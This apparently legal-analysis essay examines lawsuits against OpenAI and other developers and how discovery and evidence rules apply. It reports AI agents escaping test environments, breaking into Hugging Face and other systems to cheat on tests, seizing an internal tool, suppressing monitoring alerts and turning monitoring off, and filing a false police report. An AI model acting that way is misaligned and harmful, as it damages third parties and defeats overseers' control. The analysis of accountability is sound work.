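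His second theory relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Unlike a private plaintiff, the attorney general does not have to show that he lost money or property. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and Bonta alleges that this was true of OpenAI's promises of robust monitoring and test environments secure enough to hold its models. These promises are more specific than a boast that safety is core to the company's mission, so OpenAI will find them harder to dismiss as puffery.

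A practice is unlawful if it violates some other law, and SB 53 would be a natural one to use. It requires major developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish (Fortune, 2026). In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating this requirement by releasing a new coding model. An SB 53 claim would require the state to prove what OpenAI promised in its framework and what it actually did, which is close to what someone studying catastrophic risk would want to know.

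Bonta is asking for an injunction, abatement of the nuisance, the profits OpenAI made from the practices he calls risky, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a judge treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted a million Californians as victims of the misleading promises, the maximum would be $5 billion. California courts took something like the second approach in a case over Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants, where they counted each misleading communication as a violation and the company ended up owing about $302 million.

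This gives the state a financial reason to focus on what OpenAI told its customers. The incidents matter more for the injunction, because a judge cannot sensibly change how OpenAI tests its models without learning how the tests went wrong.

### Why the case depends on control

To get an injunction or an abatement order, Bonta has to show that the danger continues. If the attack on Hugging Face was a single accident and OpenAI has fixed the cause, there may be nothing left to abate. He therefore needs evidence about the other incidents, OpenAI's newer models, and how it monitors those models now. This makes his case partly about models that OpenAI has yet to finish, whereas a wrongful-death suit over GPT-4o concerns what OpenAI did before one person died.

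He also wants to prove what OpenAI knew before the attack. The complaint alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Missing the signs would mean its monitoring was poor, but if somebody saw them and carried on, the company knowingly took the risk. OpenAI says it realized it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

A private suit filed on September 29 makes that explanation harder to accept. The plaintiff is Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, whose complaint draws heavily on OpenAI's technical report and a separate report by the research nonprofit METR. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out the sequence that LASST alleges:

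- By May 26, agents had reached the open internet.
- On June 26, they took control of an internal software tool.
- On July 5, OpenAI took the compromised tool offline.
- On July 7, it resumed the tests.
- On July 10 and 11, agents attacked Hugging Face.

If these dates are right, somebody at OpenAI decided to restart the tests three days before the attack began. The staff may have known exactly what had happened, or they may have thought they had repaired an ordinary software fault, not realizing that agents had caused it. Messages from those two days in July would probably show which. They would be more useful than the launch minutes in the hypothetical suicide case, because they would show how OpenAI weighed the risk of agents escaping against the downsides of waiting.

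METR had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, but a judge does not have to accept that restriction.

The suit is a less promising source of evidence about other catastrophic dangers. It concerns cyberattacks and containment, so Bonta has no more reason than a suicide victim's family to ask for the results of tests for biological risks. Even on loss of control, the fact that agents broke into a website to cheat on a test is weak evidence of whether a system could resist people trying to shut it down.

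Some of OpenAI's later disclosures are closer to that concern. Boone notes that, according to the complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. A month later, the company published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta can use both reports to argue that the danger is growing, and OpenAI released them without a court order.

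### Defenses that could narrow the case

OpenAI has publicly said that Bonta singled it out. Pusateri said the suit concerned a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", and pointed to OpenAI's published reports, strengthened safeguards, and new framework for recognizing when agents depart from its instructions. This argument has some merit. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or simply instruct the models to behave. If every developer monitors agents this way, OpenAI can argue that it met industry standards.

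But a court can find a whole industry careless, as in the case of the tugboat owner without a radio. The argument also works against OpenAI, because if every major lab had identified the danger before July, OpenAI can hardly claim that it was unforeseeable.

Foreseeability may decide much of the case. OpenAI called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and a company has a better excuse for failing to prevent something that has never happened before. Bonta replies that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and that the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. To settle this, a judge or jury would have to examine what OpenAI's earlier tests had shown about its models' hacking abilities and tendency to break rules, so OpenAI's defense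 would bring some of the most valuable evidence into the case.

Since January 1, 2026, California law has barred developers from arguing in their defense that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". Bonta made the same point at his press conference, saying that he would not "pass off the blame to machines" (Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). A defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that a particular claim requires knowledge it did not have.

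Knowledge is especially hard to establish when an agent did the hacking. LASST's complaint cites METR's finding that some agents had described their own conduct in their reasoning as "out of scope and unethical". If an employee had written that while breaking into another company, a plaintiff could argue that the employer was responsible for what the employee knew. A court probably would not treat an agent's reasoning the same way. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) describes the attack as harm without malicious intent. If that is right, a plaintiff who needs to prove intent will have to show that OpenAI's staff had it.

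OpenAI can also argue that the harm was not public. Hugging Face is a single company based in New York, and an intrusion into its servers looks at first like a private dispute between two businesses. Bonta's reply is that the agents attacked other targets too, and that any computer connected to the internet could be next. If a judge rejected that reply and dismissed the nuisance claim, Bonta could continue with the claim that OpenAI misled the public. But he would then mainly need evidence about OpenAI's promises and whether they were true, and could lose his best reason for asking about future models.

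The defense most likely to shrink the case is that OpenAI has already fixed the problem. A judge who believed this might see no need for an injunction, leaving only penalties for past conduct. But OpenAI would have to support the claim with evidence, and Bonta could ask for records of any incidents since the fix. If those records were embarrassing, OpenAI might prefer not to use this defense.

### Private plaintiffs

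Hugging Face has the most straightforward private claim. California's computer crime law lets the owner of a computer system sue for damages and an injunction if someone knowingly and without permission accesses it and causes a loss. Modal's customer might have a similar claim. Such a plaintiff would start with unusually good evidence, because its own systems recorded what the agents did. It would need discovery mainly to learn what OpenAI's employees knew and decided.

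Hugging Face had not sued when LASST filed its case. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told WIRED there were "structural reasons" for this. One possible reason is that Nvidia, which bought Hugging Face for roughly $13 billion in September, sells chips to OpenAI. The victims of an agent's break-in are often technology companies that do business with the developer or hope to. Unlike a bereaved parent, they have a business relationship to protect, so they may prefer an apology and a quiet repair to a lawsuit.

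LASST does not own any of the systems the agents attacked, so it sued under the Unfair Competition Law and used the computer crime law to argue that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful. It alleges that OpenAI's employees caused the intrusion "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (deliberately avoiding the truth) by turning off the models' cyber safeguards and giving the models tasks they could not solve as intended. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST also alleges that OpenAI knew before the attack that hundreds of its agents were out of control. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

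As a private plaintiff, LASST must show a loss of its own. It says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to briefing regulators, other groups and the public about the attack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar use of staff time in the doctors' association case. But OpenAI can respond that a group like LASST exists to explain AI incidents to regulators, so the attack caused it no loss. If the judge agrees, the case will end before discovery.

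LASST wants an injunction but no damages, so OpenAI has less to offer it in exchange for silence. Part of the order it seeks would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers without permission, including through agents. That part would do little to stop agents whose escape nobody had noticed. LASST also asks the court to prohibit unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public, and this could cover the decision to run tests without adequate monitoring.

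The day before LASST sued, Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. Florida made the request in the consumer case it had filed in June, a month before OpenAI disclosed the attack. A state that already has a broad suit against a developer can evidently try to use it after a new incident instead of filing a new one.

### Incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta

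Anthropic has also disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered real systems during cybersecurity tests, and Google and Meta have confirmed intrusions by their models. The November suit by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and other nonprofits covers these three companies as well as OpenAI. LASST represents the nonprofits, along with one of the law firms from its own case.

Their complaint lists some incidents that seem almost trivial compared with the attack on Hugging Face. Agents sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. News reports cited in the complaint attribute both incidents to Anthropic's models. The police might have wasted a few hours, and Georgia might have lost a fee. A lawyer would struggle to justify a large damages suit over either incident, but both could help show that a developer's controls often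 fail.

The nonprofits combine these incidents with the companies' own statements about catastrophe. They cite Anthropic's warning to investors on November 10 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly". If a court accepted this approach, discovery could cover five developers and almost every danger their models might pose. But a judge could easily treat the suit as Hunt's case again, with a few real intrusions added to its claims about the end of the world. Bonta has a better chance of reaching discovery because his suit began with one serious attack by one company and he does not have to prove that he lost money.

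The Federal Trade Commission has confirmed it is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny. Bonta's suit could also produce evidence about OpenAI's competitors, because either side in a lawsuit can subpoena outsiders for relevant records. If OpenAI tells the court that every major lab has the same problem, Bonta could subpoena Anthropic, Google and Meta for records of how often their agents have escaped and what the companies did to stop it.

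## What internal records plaintiffs can obtain

An attorney general can subpoena a company before suing it, as Bonta did, but a private plaintiff has to wait for discovery, where a judge decides how broad the plaintiff's requests can be. The Tumbler Ridge families and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court, where the rule on the scope of discovery is fairly strict. The Raines and the other families in the coordinated San Francisco proceeding are in California state court, where the rule is broader.

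### The federal and California tests

Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets each side obtain material that is not privileged, is relevant to a party's claim or defense, and is proportional to the needs of the case. A document can qualify even if the judge would never let a jury see it. EDRM's *Rule 26* reproduces the six factors that determine proportionality:

- the importance of the issues at stake in the case
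- the amount of money in dispute
- each side's access to the information
- each side's resources
- how much the discovery would help to resolve the issues
- whether its burden or expense outweighs its likely benefit

The committee that drafted the current version in 2015 made several comments that would help a bereaved family. It recognized that an individual may have almost no information while the other side has a great deal, and thought it proper for the side with more information to bear the heavier burden. It also warned judges against considering only the money at stake, because some cases seek to vindicate "vitally important personal or public values".

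A judge considers proportionality only after finding that the requested material is relevant. IAALS's *Proportionality Today* (2016) explains that courts "need look no further" if a request fails the relevance test. A family might argue that preventing a catastrophe is a value that counts toward proportionality, but the public importance of pathogen tests cannot justify a request for them in a case to which they are irrelevant.

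California's rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Code of Civil Procedure*, covers anything relevant to the "subject matter" of the case that is either admissible or appears "reasonably calculated" to lead to admissible evidence. The federal rules had similar language until the 2015 committee deleted it, partly because lawyers were misusing the "reasonably calculated" phrase to define the scope of discovery. California judges apply both phrases liberally and usually resolve doubts in favor of disclosure, according to a trial court's tentative ruling in Trellis' *Rodriguez vs General Motors LLC*.

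The subject matter of a suicide case is arguably the safety of ChatGPT, not just whether it encouraged one person to die. However, the family would still need to explain how a pathogen test might lead to admissible evidence. *Scope of Civil Discovery* (Micheli, 2026) notes that California judges must also limit discovery when its burden clearly outweighs the likelihood of finding admissible evidence. Close calls should therefore favor the family.

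Both rules apply to the Soelberg deaths. The state case focuses on the killing of Soelberg's mother and the federal case on his suicide, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). If OpenAI has to find a document for the state case, it will struggle to convince the federal judge that producing another copy would be a burden.

### How the complaint sets the range

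The chatbot suits have produced few public rulings on discovery. Garcia's case closed after the parties settled in January 2026, according to a later order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2026). In San Francisco, Judge Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). For now, the best guides to what plaintiffs can obtain are an antitrust suit in Texas and the copyright suits against OpenAI.

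In *X Corp. v. Apple Inc.* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, X Corp. and xAI accuse Apple and OpenAI of unlawfully keeping xAI's chatbot, Grok, from being built into the iPhone. They asked for OpenAI's source code, arguing that it would show whether Apple could have integrated several chatbots. Magistrate Judge Hal Ray denied the request, holding that the claim of unlawful exclusion "sets the boundaries of relevant discovery" and that the code fell outside them.

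The plaintiffs also wanted the files of Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. 9to5Mac's *xAI accused of destroying evidence in antitrust case against Apple and OpenAI* reports that the court refused again because Leike had not worked on the Apple project and had left OpenAI too early. In a suit over the launch of GPT-4o, however, the date of his departure would be a reason to search his files. He resigned in May 2024, within days of the launch, and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

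The third refusal matters more to the states suing over safety promises. X Corp. and xAI argued that Apple had promoted ChatGPT as the safest chatbot while restricting its own employees' use of it. In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas ordered Apple to produce its AI policies but not every document relating to them. Ray reasoned that a company might sensibly restrict even the safest product. A state suing over a false safety claim could more easily show that such documents were relevant, because the claim would be at issue. But OpenAI could adapt Ray's reasoning and argue that its public assurances can be true even if employees worry about a model.

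A family's lawyers should therefore think about discovery when they write the complaint. If they allege only that GPT-4o encouraged a suicidal teenager, they can expect records about self-harm. If they also allege that OpenAI approved the model after rushing all its safety tests into a week, the whole testing schedule becomes relevant. The second allegation needs some factual basis, which the Raines found in news reports. As the 2015 committee acknowledged, lawyers can also use documents from an early round of discovery to add a claim. The new claim may then widen the next round.

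### Release minutes and test results

Under the federal rule, the family in the hypothetical suicide case should be able to get the release minutes if their complaint challenges the decision to launch. If the developer blacks out the line about biological tests, the family can point out that many federal judges disapprove of such redactions in an otherwise relevant document, partly because the other side cannot check them. Their argument would be stronger in California, where the line only has to be relevant to the subject matter of the case.

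The records of a release decision may be spread across a slide deck, a sign-off form and a chat thread. If lawyers ask only for "minutes", the company could truthfully say it has none. Lawyers would do better to ask for all records of who approved the launch, when, and on what information.

The biological test results would probably not meet the federal relevance standard in a suicide case. In California, the family could argue that the results might lead to evidence that testers had run out of time, but a judge could reply that the schedule would show this just as well. Ray wrote that he would not order a party to reveal highly sensitive information until the other side had tried to get what it needed elsewhere. For an AI model, the published system card is an obvious source to try first.

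Plaintiffs can obtain very sensitive technical material if it is central to their claim. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that in January 2025, a federal judge in California ordered OpenAI to produce a complete training dataset in an intellectual property case. The dataset could show whether OpenAI had copied the plaintiffs' work. Bonta's request for the results of hacking tests would be similar, because those results bear on whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face.

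Companies may resist requests about unfinished models more strongly. When authors suing OpenAI sought documents about models still in development, the company argued that the request was burdensome and irrelevant, according to Law360's *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*. Bonta has a better answer to that argument than the authors did, because he wants a court to change how OpenAI tests its next models.

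Whether plaintiffs can obtain test records also depends on who ran the test and why. In 2024, a federal judge in California protected tests of ChatGPT that the plaintiffs' lawyers had designed, even though the complaint included some of the results (Law360's *After Dismissing UCL Claim, Judge Relieves Plaintiffs Of ChatGPT Discovery* (2024)). The judge treated the prompts as work product, meaning material prepared for litigation, and found that they revealed the lawyers' thinking. A developer could use the same doctrine to protect tests its lawyers designed after an incident to prepare for a lawsuit. It would have much more trouble protecting routine pre-launch tests, just as Premera had trouble protecting its security audits.

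### Incident logs

Developers keep records of conversations their systems flag, accounts they ban, and agents that exceed their limits. The federal committee listed "other incidents of the same type, or involving the same product" as an example of material that can be relevant if the request is suitably focused. A family suing over a suicide involving GPT-4o can therefore ask how often the model discussed suicide with other users. In federal court, the family would have little chance of getting records of an agent's break-in, because that is a different type of incident and probably involves a newer model. The subject-matter test improves their odds only slightly, because the break-in records would still have to lead to evidence about the suicide.

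The plaintiffs in the copyright litigation obtained a very large number of logs. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including those that users had deleted, because they might show the chatbot reproducing the plaintiffs' work. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Procedural Frontier of AI Litigation*, some critics thought the order exceeded the court's proper role, while others thought the court was filling a gap left by legislators. OpenAI's duty to keep saving new logs under the order ended that September.

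In July 2025, while that duty was still in force, the plaintiffs asked the court for a sample of 120 million of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI retains. OpenAI proposed 20 million with identifying details removed, but later objected on privacy grounds to handing over all 20 million, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes. Wang ordered it to hand them all over in November. She found that OpenAI had not explained how its users' privacy was at risk when a protective order already covered the logs (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025)). A district judge upheld the order. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). If none of the logs overlap, the total is 108 million, close to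 what the plaintiffs first requested.

A random sample of conversations works well for finding common behavior, such as copying news articles, but poorly for finding rare and dangerous misuse. If one conversation in 10 million involved someone seriously planning a mass attack, a sample of 20 million would contain about two. A plaintiff looking for such misuse should ask for the conversations that OpenAI's own systems flagged. That request would also cover far fewer users, which would weaken OpenAI's objections about burden and privacy.

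Requests for a single user's records are easier to justify. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, the dispute is already about whether to make such records public. Owen (2026) reports in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the shooter's conversations in December.

### Messages about safety staffing

An engineer's message that the safety team is understaffed is relevant under either rule if the complaint blames inadequate testing. Finding such a message is difficult because the parties usually agree on a list of custodians, the people whose files the company will search, and the company generally chooses them. In Texas, Ray required X Corp. and xAI to show that each custodian they wanted to add had unique and relevant evidence. In another case, a judge refused to let authors add a former OpenAI manager,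 according to Law360's *Judge Denies OpenAI's Bid For Discovery In Meta's IP Fight*. Plaintiffs therefore need to know which employees raised concerns before they can get those employees' messages, and press interviews with former employees may be their best source of names.

Once a person is on the list, judges have been willing to order the production of more than official email. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the journal of its president, Greg Brockman, which had come to light in Musk's suit. She also ordered OpenAI and Microsoft to produce some employees' direct messages on X. OpenAI had argued that a California labor law prevented it from asking employees for access to their accounts, as SDNY Blog's *Magistrate Judge Wang State Law Prohibiting Employers Access to Employees Social Media* explains. People often write more candidly in journals and direct messages than in minutes they expect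 a lawyer to read.

These messages are also easy to lose. OpenAI has accused xAI of telling employees to use tools that automatically delete their messages, even though xAI was planning to sue. If a company routinely deleted a chat a year before anyone expected a lawsuit, plaintiffs cannot obtain it, and a court has no reason to penalize the company.

### Burden and trade secrets

A company that objects that a request is too burdensome normally has to explain what complying would involve. The 2015 committee warned that a "boilerplate objection" is not enough. Judges often narrow the request to certain dates, employees or search terms, or order a sample. They can also make the side requesting the records pay part of the cost, though the committee did not want this to become common.

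Trade secrets have no absolute protection in discovery. If a secret is important to the case, a judge will often let the other side's outside lawyers and experts see it, but no one else. They may have to read source code on a computer with no internet connection. A judge could handle biological test results similarly, perhaps by letting one expert check whether testers had finished their work and report back without copying the results. The expert would learn how dangerous the model was but could not tell the public.

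A developer can also make a sensitive record unnecessary by conceding the point it would prove. In Texas, OpenAI offered not to argue that source code made it technically impossible to integrate Grok. X Corp. and xAI rejected the offer, and Ray still denied them the code. In a suicide case, a developer might concede that it had time to run more tests before launch. The family would welcome not having to prove the point, but the concession would be a setback for people who wanted the testing records made public.

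### Privilege and the deleted datasets

Privilege covers legal advice but not the underlying facts, and copying a lawyer into a business discussion does not make it legal advice. In October 2025, Wang rejected OpenAI's confidentiality claims over most of a set of Slack messages and emails for this reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). Judges can check a doubtful claim by reading the disputed documents privately, as Wang did with a sample in the same litigation.

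The harder dispute was over why OpenAI had deleted two datasets of pirated books, which it had used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In 2024 its lawyers told the plaintiffs that OpenAI had deleted them in 2022 "due to their non-use". When the plaintiffs asked for more detail, OpenAI replied that its reasons were privileged, and at one point said that all of them were. Wang ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had waived its privilege. She gave three grounds: OpenAI had revealed one of the reasons, kept changing its position, and put its good faith at issue by denying that it had willfully infringed copyright.

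In February 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein overturned her ruling on all three grounds (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2026). He wrote that the statement about non-use did not reveal any legal advice and that OpenAI had consistently claimed privilege over its communications with lawyers. On the third ground, he distinguished denying an accusation from offering a defense. A company that merely denies acting willfully keeps its privilege, but one that tells a jury it believed its conduct was lawful may have to reveal what its lawyers told it.

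To keep its privilege, OpenAI promised not to offer evidence that it believed its conduct was legal. Giving up that evidence could increase the damages it owes, because under copyright law a defendant who proves good faith may owe as little as $200 per work, while a willful infringer may owe up to $150,000. Developers in safety cases could face a similar choice. Florida alleges that Altman cited legal advice when he said a new model did not need a safety review. The state could ask to see that advice if he relied on it in his defense, but it would probably stay confidential if he only denied being careless.

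Stein also agreed with Wang that the crime-fraud exception did not apply. This exception removes privilege from communications that a client used to commit or conceal a crime or fraud, and the plaintiffs had not shown enough reason to suspect that the messages about the deletion were used that way. Minnesota had succeeded with a similar argument against the tobacco companies, but only after uncovering evidence of a decades-long deception. Plaintiffs suing an AI developer probably can't get its lawyers' messages this way just by showing that a launch looks reckless.

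### National security

No public ruling in these AI cases appears to depend on national security yet, but some of the most important test results may raise the issue. Developers work with government agencies to evaluate nuclear, biological and cyber risks, and some of the details may be classified. Only the federal government, not the developer, can claim the state secrets privilege, and the head of the department concerned must do so formally. The Justice Department has already intervened on xAI's side in the pollution suit, so it might also intervene for a developer whose records it wanted to protect.

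The leading precedent on state secrets, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), began as an ordinary injury suit. An Air Force plane testing secret equipment crashed in Georgia in 1948, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The government refused to hand over the accident report, and the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without requiring a judge to read the report. It became public about half a century later. It described maintenance failures and revealed little, if anything, about the secret equipment. A family suing an AI developer should therefore ask for a judge to review withheld records privately, or for an unclassified summary stating which tests were complete at launch.

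### Questioning senior executives

Lawyers can question witnesses under oath before trial in depositions. Courts often protect the most senior executives from depositions, because otherwise every plaintiff could demand to question the chief executive. The plaintiff usually has to show that the executive has unique personal knowledge, and often has to question lower-ranking employees first. California's state courts apply a similar rule.

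In April 2026, Apple asked the Texas court to bar X Corp. from deposing Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive (Jarvis 2026, *Apple Fights X's Bid To Depose Cook Over OpenAI Deal*). In his May order, Ray refused a related request to search Cook's files because the plaintiffs had not explained what Cook would have that other people lacked. But he ordered a search of the files of Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, who had probably been a key decision-maker on the ChatGPT deal.

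Altman would have more trouble than Cook avoiding a deposition. The families allege that he personally moved GPT-4o's launch date and overruled employees who wanted more time, so he may be the only person who can explain why. Many of the families have also named him as a defendant. By contrast, plaintiffs who blame only "OpenAI" for a bad design have little reason to depose him.

Plaintiffs can also require a company to choose a witness to speak for it, and to prepare that person to answer questions on listed topics. A useful topic would be how the company decides that a model is ready for release. In her March ruling in the copyright litigation, Wang found that OpenAI's chosen witness was not properly prepared, and that the witness's answers and the lawyers' objections had frustrated the questioning. Judges can order a company to try again, but each failed deposition delays the plaintiffs.

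### What plaintiffs have to hand over

In October 2025, OpenAI asked the Raines for "all documents relating to memorial services or events in the honor of the decedent". Dupré, citing the Financial Times, reports in *OpenAI Makes Bizarre Demand of Family* that the request covered videos, photographs, eulogies and lists of attendees. The family's lawyers called it "intentional harassment".

The material could be relevant to OpenAI's defense that Adam's death had other causes, since a eulogy might mention earlier struggles and a guest list would identify friends to question. California's broad discovery standard helps OpenAI here, just as it helps the family ask for launch records. But the judge can also weigh how intrusive a request is, and California's constitution protects privacy. A judge might reasonably allow questions to a few close friends but refuse the guest list. No ruling on the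 request appears to be public.

Wealthy plaintiffs face similar demands. Ray ordered X Corp. and xAI to search Musk's email accounts at Tesla and SpaceX, which were not suing, because Musk controlled the accounts. In June, another judge in Texas confirmed that X Corp. and xAI had to produce the emails (Koenig, 2026, *Musk's SpaceX, Tesla Emails Fair Game For Apple, OpenAI*). Judges also turn developers down. One rejected OpenAI's demand that authors hand over a broad range of material from their separate suit against Meta, because he could not see why OpenAI needed it.

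Campaigners who support a bridging suit can also expect requests for their records. During its fight with Musk in 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofit critics, including the Midas Project, for information about their funding and communications. A group that advises a family's lawyers might have to hire its own. If one of the group's emails described the family's case as a way to expose catastrophic risk, it would help OpenAI argue that the family's requests for OpenAI's test results have little to do with the death.

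## What a judge lets the jury hear

A family that has obtained the launch minutes still has to persuade a judge to let jurors read them. Lawyers mostly argue about this shortly before trial, in motions in limine, which ask the judge to rule on a piece of evidence before anyone mentions it to the jury. Federal judges apply the Federal Rules of Evidence. California's state judges, who are hearing the Raines' case and many of the other chatbot suits, apply the state's Evidence Code, which is similar on most of the points below.

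### Relevance, prejudice and character

Rule 401 sets a low bar for relevance. Evidence need only have "any tendency" to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. In the hypothetical case of the nineteen-year-old, the minutes show that the biological tests had another week to run when the executives approved the launch. If the family claims the launch was premature, that line is relevant because it suggests, if only slightly, that the executives would have gone ahead whatever state the self-harm tests were in. The biological test scores are probably irrelevant even by this standard, because they have no bearing on the young man's death.

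A judge can exclude relevant evidence under *Rule 403* if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. The word "substantially" makes the rule favor admission, as an evidence treatise notes in its section on *Rule 403 "Balancing"*. A judge who worried that talk of pathogens would distract jurors might compromise by replacing "biological tests" with "other safety tests". This would barely weaken the family's case, since the line would still show executives launching before their tests were done, but it would remove the only words that mattered to anyone hoping to learn about catastrophic risk from the trial.

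Rule 404(b) is a more awkward obstacle for bridging suits. It forbids using one bad act to show that a person has a certain character and therefore acted the same way on another occasion. The rule covers civil cases, and courts generally apply it to companies too, so the family can't argue that executives who cut short the biological tests are the kind of people who would cut short the self-harm tests. Yet supporters of bridging suits want the public to draw much the same inference in reverse, from carelessness about suicide to carelessness about pathogens. The
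 public can do so because the rule applies only in court.

The family can use the line for other purposes, because the rule allows evidence of other acts to prove things such as motive, knowledge or a plan. They could argue that it shows the executives launched to beat a competitor and knew their testing was incomplete. They could also argue that the biological tests were not a separate act, because the executives dealt with both sets of tests in a single decision. That second argument would not work for evidence that the company had rushed a different model two years earlier.

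Expert witnesses must also satisfy Rule 702. The side calling an expert must show that the person is qualified, that the testimony will help the jury, and that it rests on sufficient facts and a reliable method. In a suicide case, even a leading expert on engineered viruses might have nothing relevant to tell the jury. The most useful expert might be someone who could say whether another month of testing would have caught the fault.

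### When another incident is similar enough

Plaintiffs often want jurors to hear about other people the product has hurt. In a product liability case, the Tenth Circuit (1999), a federal appeals court, held that such evidence can show a defect or that the company had notice of the danger, if the circumstances were "substantially similar" to those of the plaintiff's case. How similar they must be often depends on what the plaintiff is trying to prove. Plaintiff Magazine's *Other accidents* explains that in California the purpose of the evidence determines what the party offering it must establish first.

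Suppose that six months before the nineteen-year-old died, another user complained to the developer that its chatbot had encouraged her to stop eating. Her complaint is weak evidence that the model was defective in how it talked about suicide, because the fault might have been different. It is much better evidence that the developer knew its model went along with despairing users. To show that knowledge, the complaint need only have been enough to alert a careful company.

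Not every court relaxes the standard. In *Godfrey v. Precision*, a suit over an aircraft engine whose carburetor had allegedly failed, the trial judge let the plaintiffs show jurors documents on more than 100 problems with other engines, supposedly just to prove that the manufacturer knew of the defect. Most of the problems involved a competitor's larger engine with a different carburetor, and a Florida appeals court held that admitting the documents was a serious enough error to overturn the result. A federal judge in Alaska likewise excluded evidence of five other accidents and incidents from a case over a fatal plane crash, even as proof of notice, according to Mondaq's *Alaska federal court excludes evidence of not substantially similar events*.

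The chatbot families could run into the same difficulty. In October 2024, about six months before Adam Raine died, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's death. The Raines could argue that from then on, everyone at OpenAI who followed the news knew that a chatbot might contribute to a teenager's suicide. A judge who followed the Florida court's reasoning might reply that Character.AI was another company's product with a different design. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother in August 2025, so her death can't show what OpenAI knew when Adam died that April, though it might help to show that GPT-4o was defective.

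A weapons test is also most likely to reach the jury in a suicide case as evidence of notice. If OpenAI's testers had earlier obtained instructions for a weapon by claiming to be writing a story, as Adam allegedly did to discuss suicide, the result would show that the company knew the excuse worked. The model would have failed in the same way in both conversations, even though the subjects were different. A test of the model's knowledge of virology would have no such connection to Adam's case.

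In the cases over escaped agents, earlier incidents may be the most important evidence of notice. The nonprofit law group LASST alleges that OpenAI's agents reached the open internet in May and took over an internal tool in June. Either event, even if it did no damage, would be strong evidence that the company should have foreseen the July attack on Hugging Face. California's figure of more than 80 losses of control is harder to use, because the state would need details of each incident to show that any was similar, and it accuses OpenAI of withholding those details.

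Under federal Rule 407, a plaintiff can't use a safeguard that a company added after an injury to prove that the company was negligent. But if the company claims that the safeguard was impossible at the time of the injury, the plaintiff can use it to rebut that claim.

### The dispute over Stuart Russell

*Musk v. Altman* is the clearest test so far of whether jurors may hear about an AI catastrophe. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued the company, Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in 2024. He claimed they had betrayed its charitable mission in pursuit of profit. The mission was to develop AI safely for the benefit of humanity, so Musk's lawyers wanted jurors to understand what might happen if OpenAI abandoned it. They hired Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied AI for nearly fifty years.

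OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to exclude Russell. At a March 2026 hearing, its lawyer said Russell had put the existential risk from AI at 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years, Local News Matters reported. Compounded, that is roughly 10 to 26 percent over the decade (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10 and 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26). The lawyer argued that the estimate had no scientific basis and might make jurors worry about themselves and their families. Musk's side said it was citing industry leaders' estimates only to show that a risk existed.

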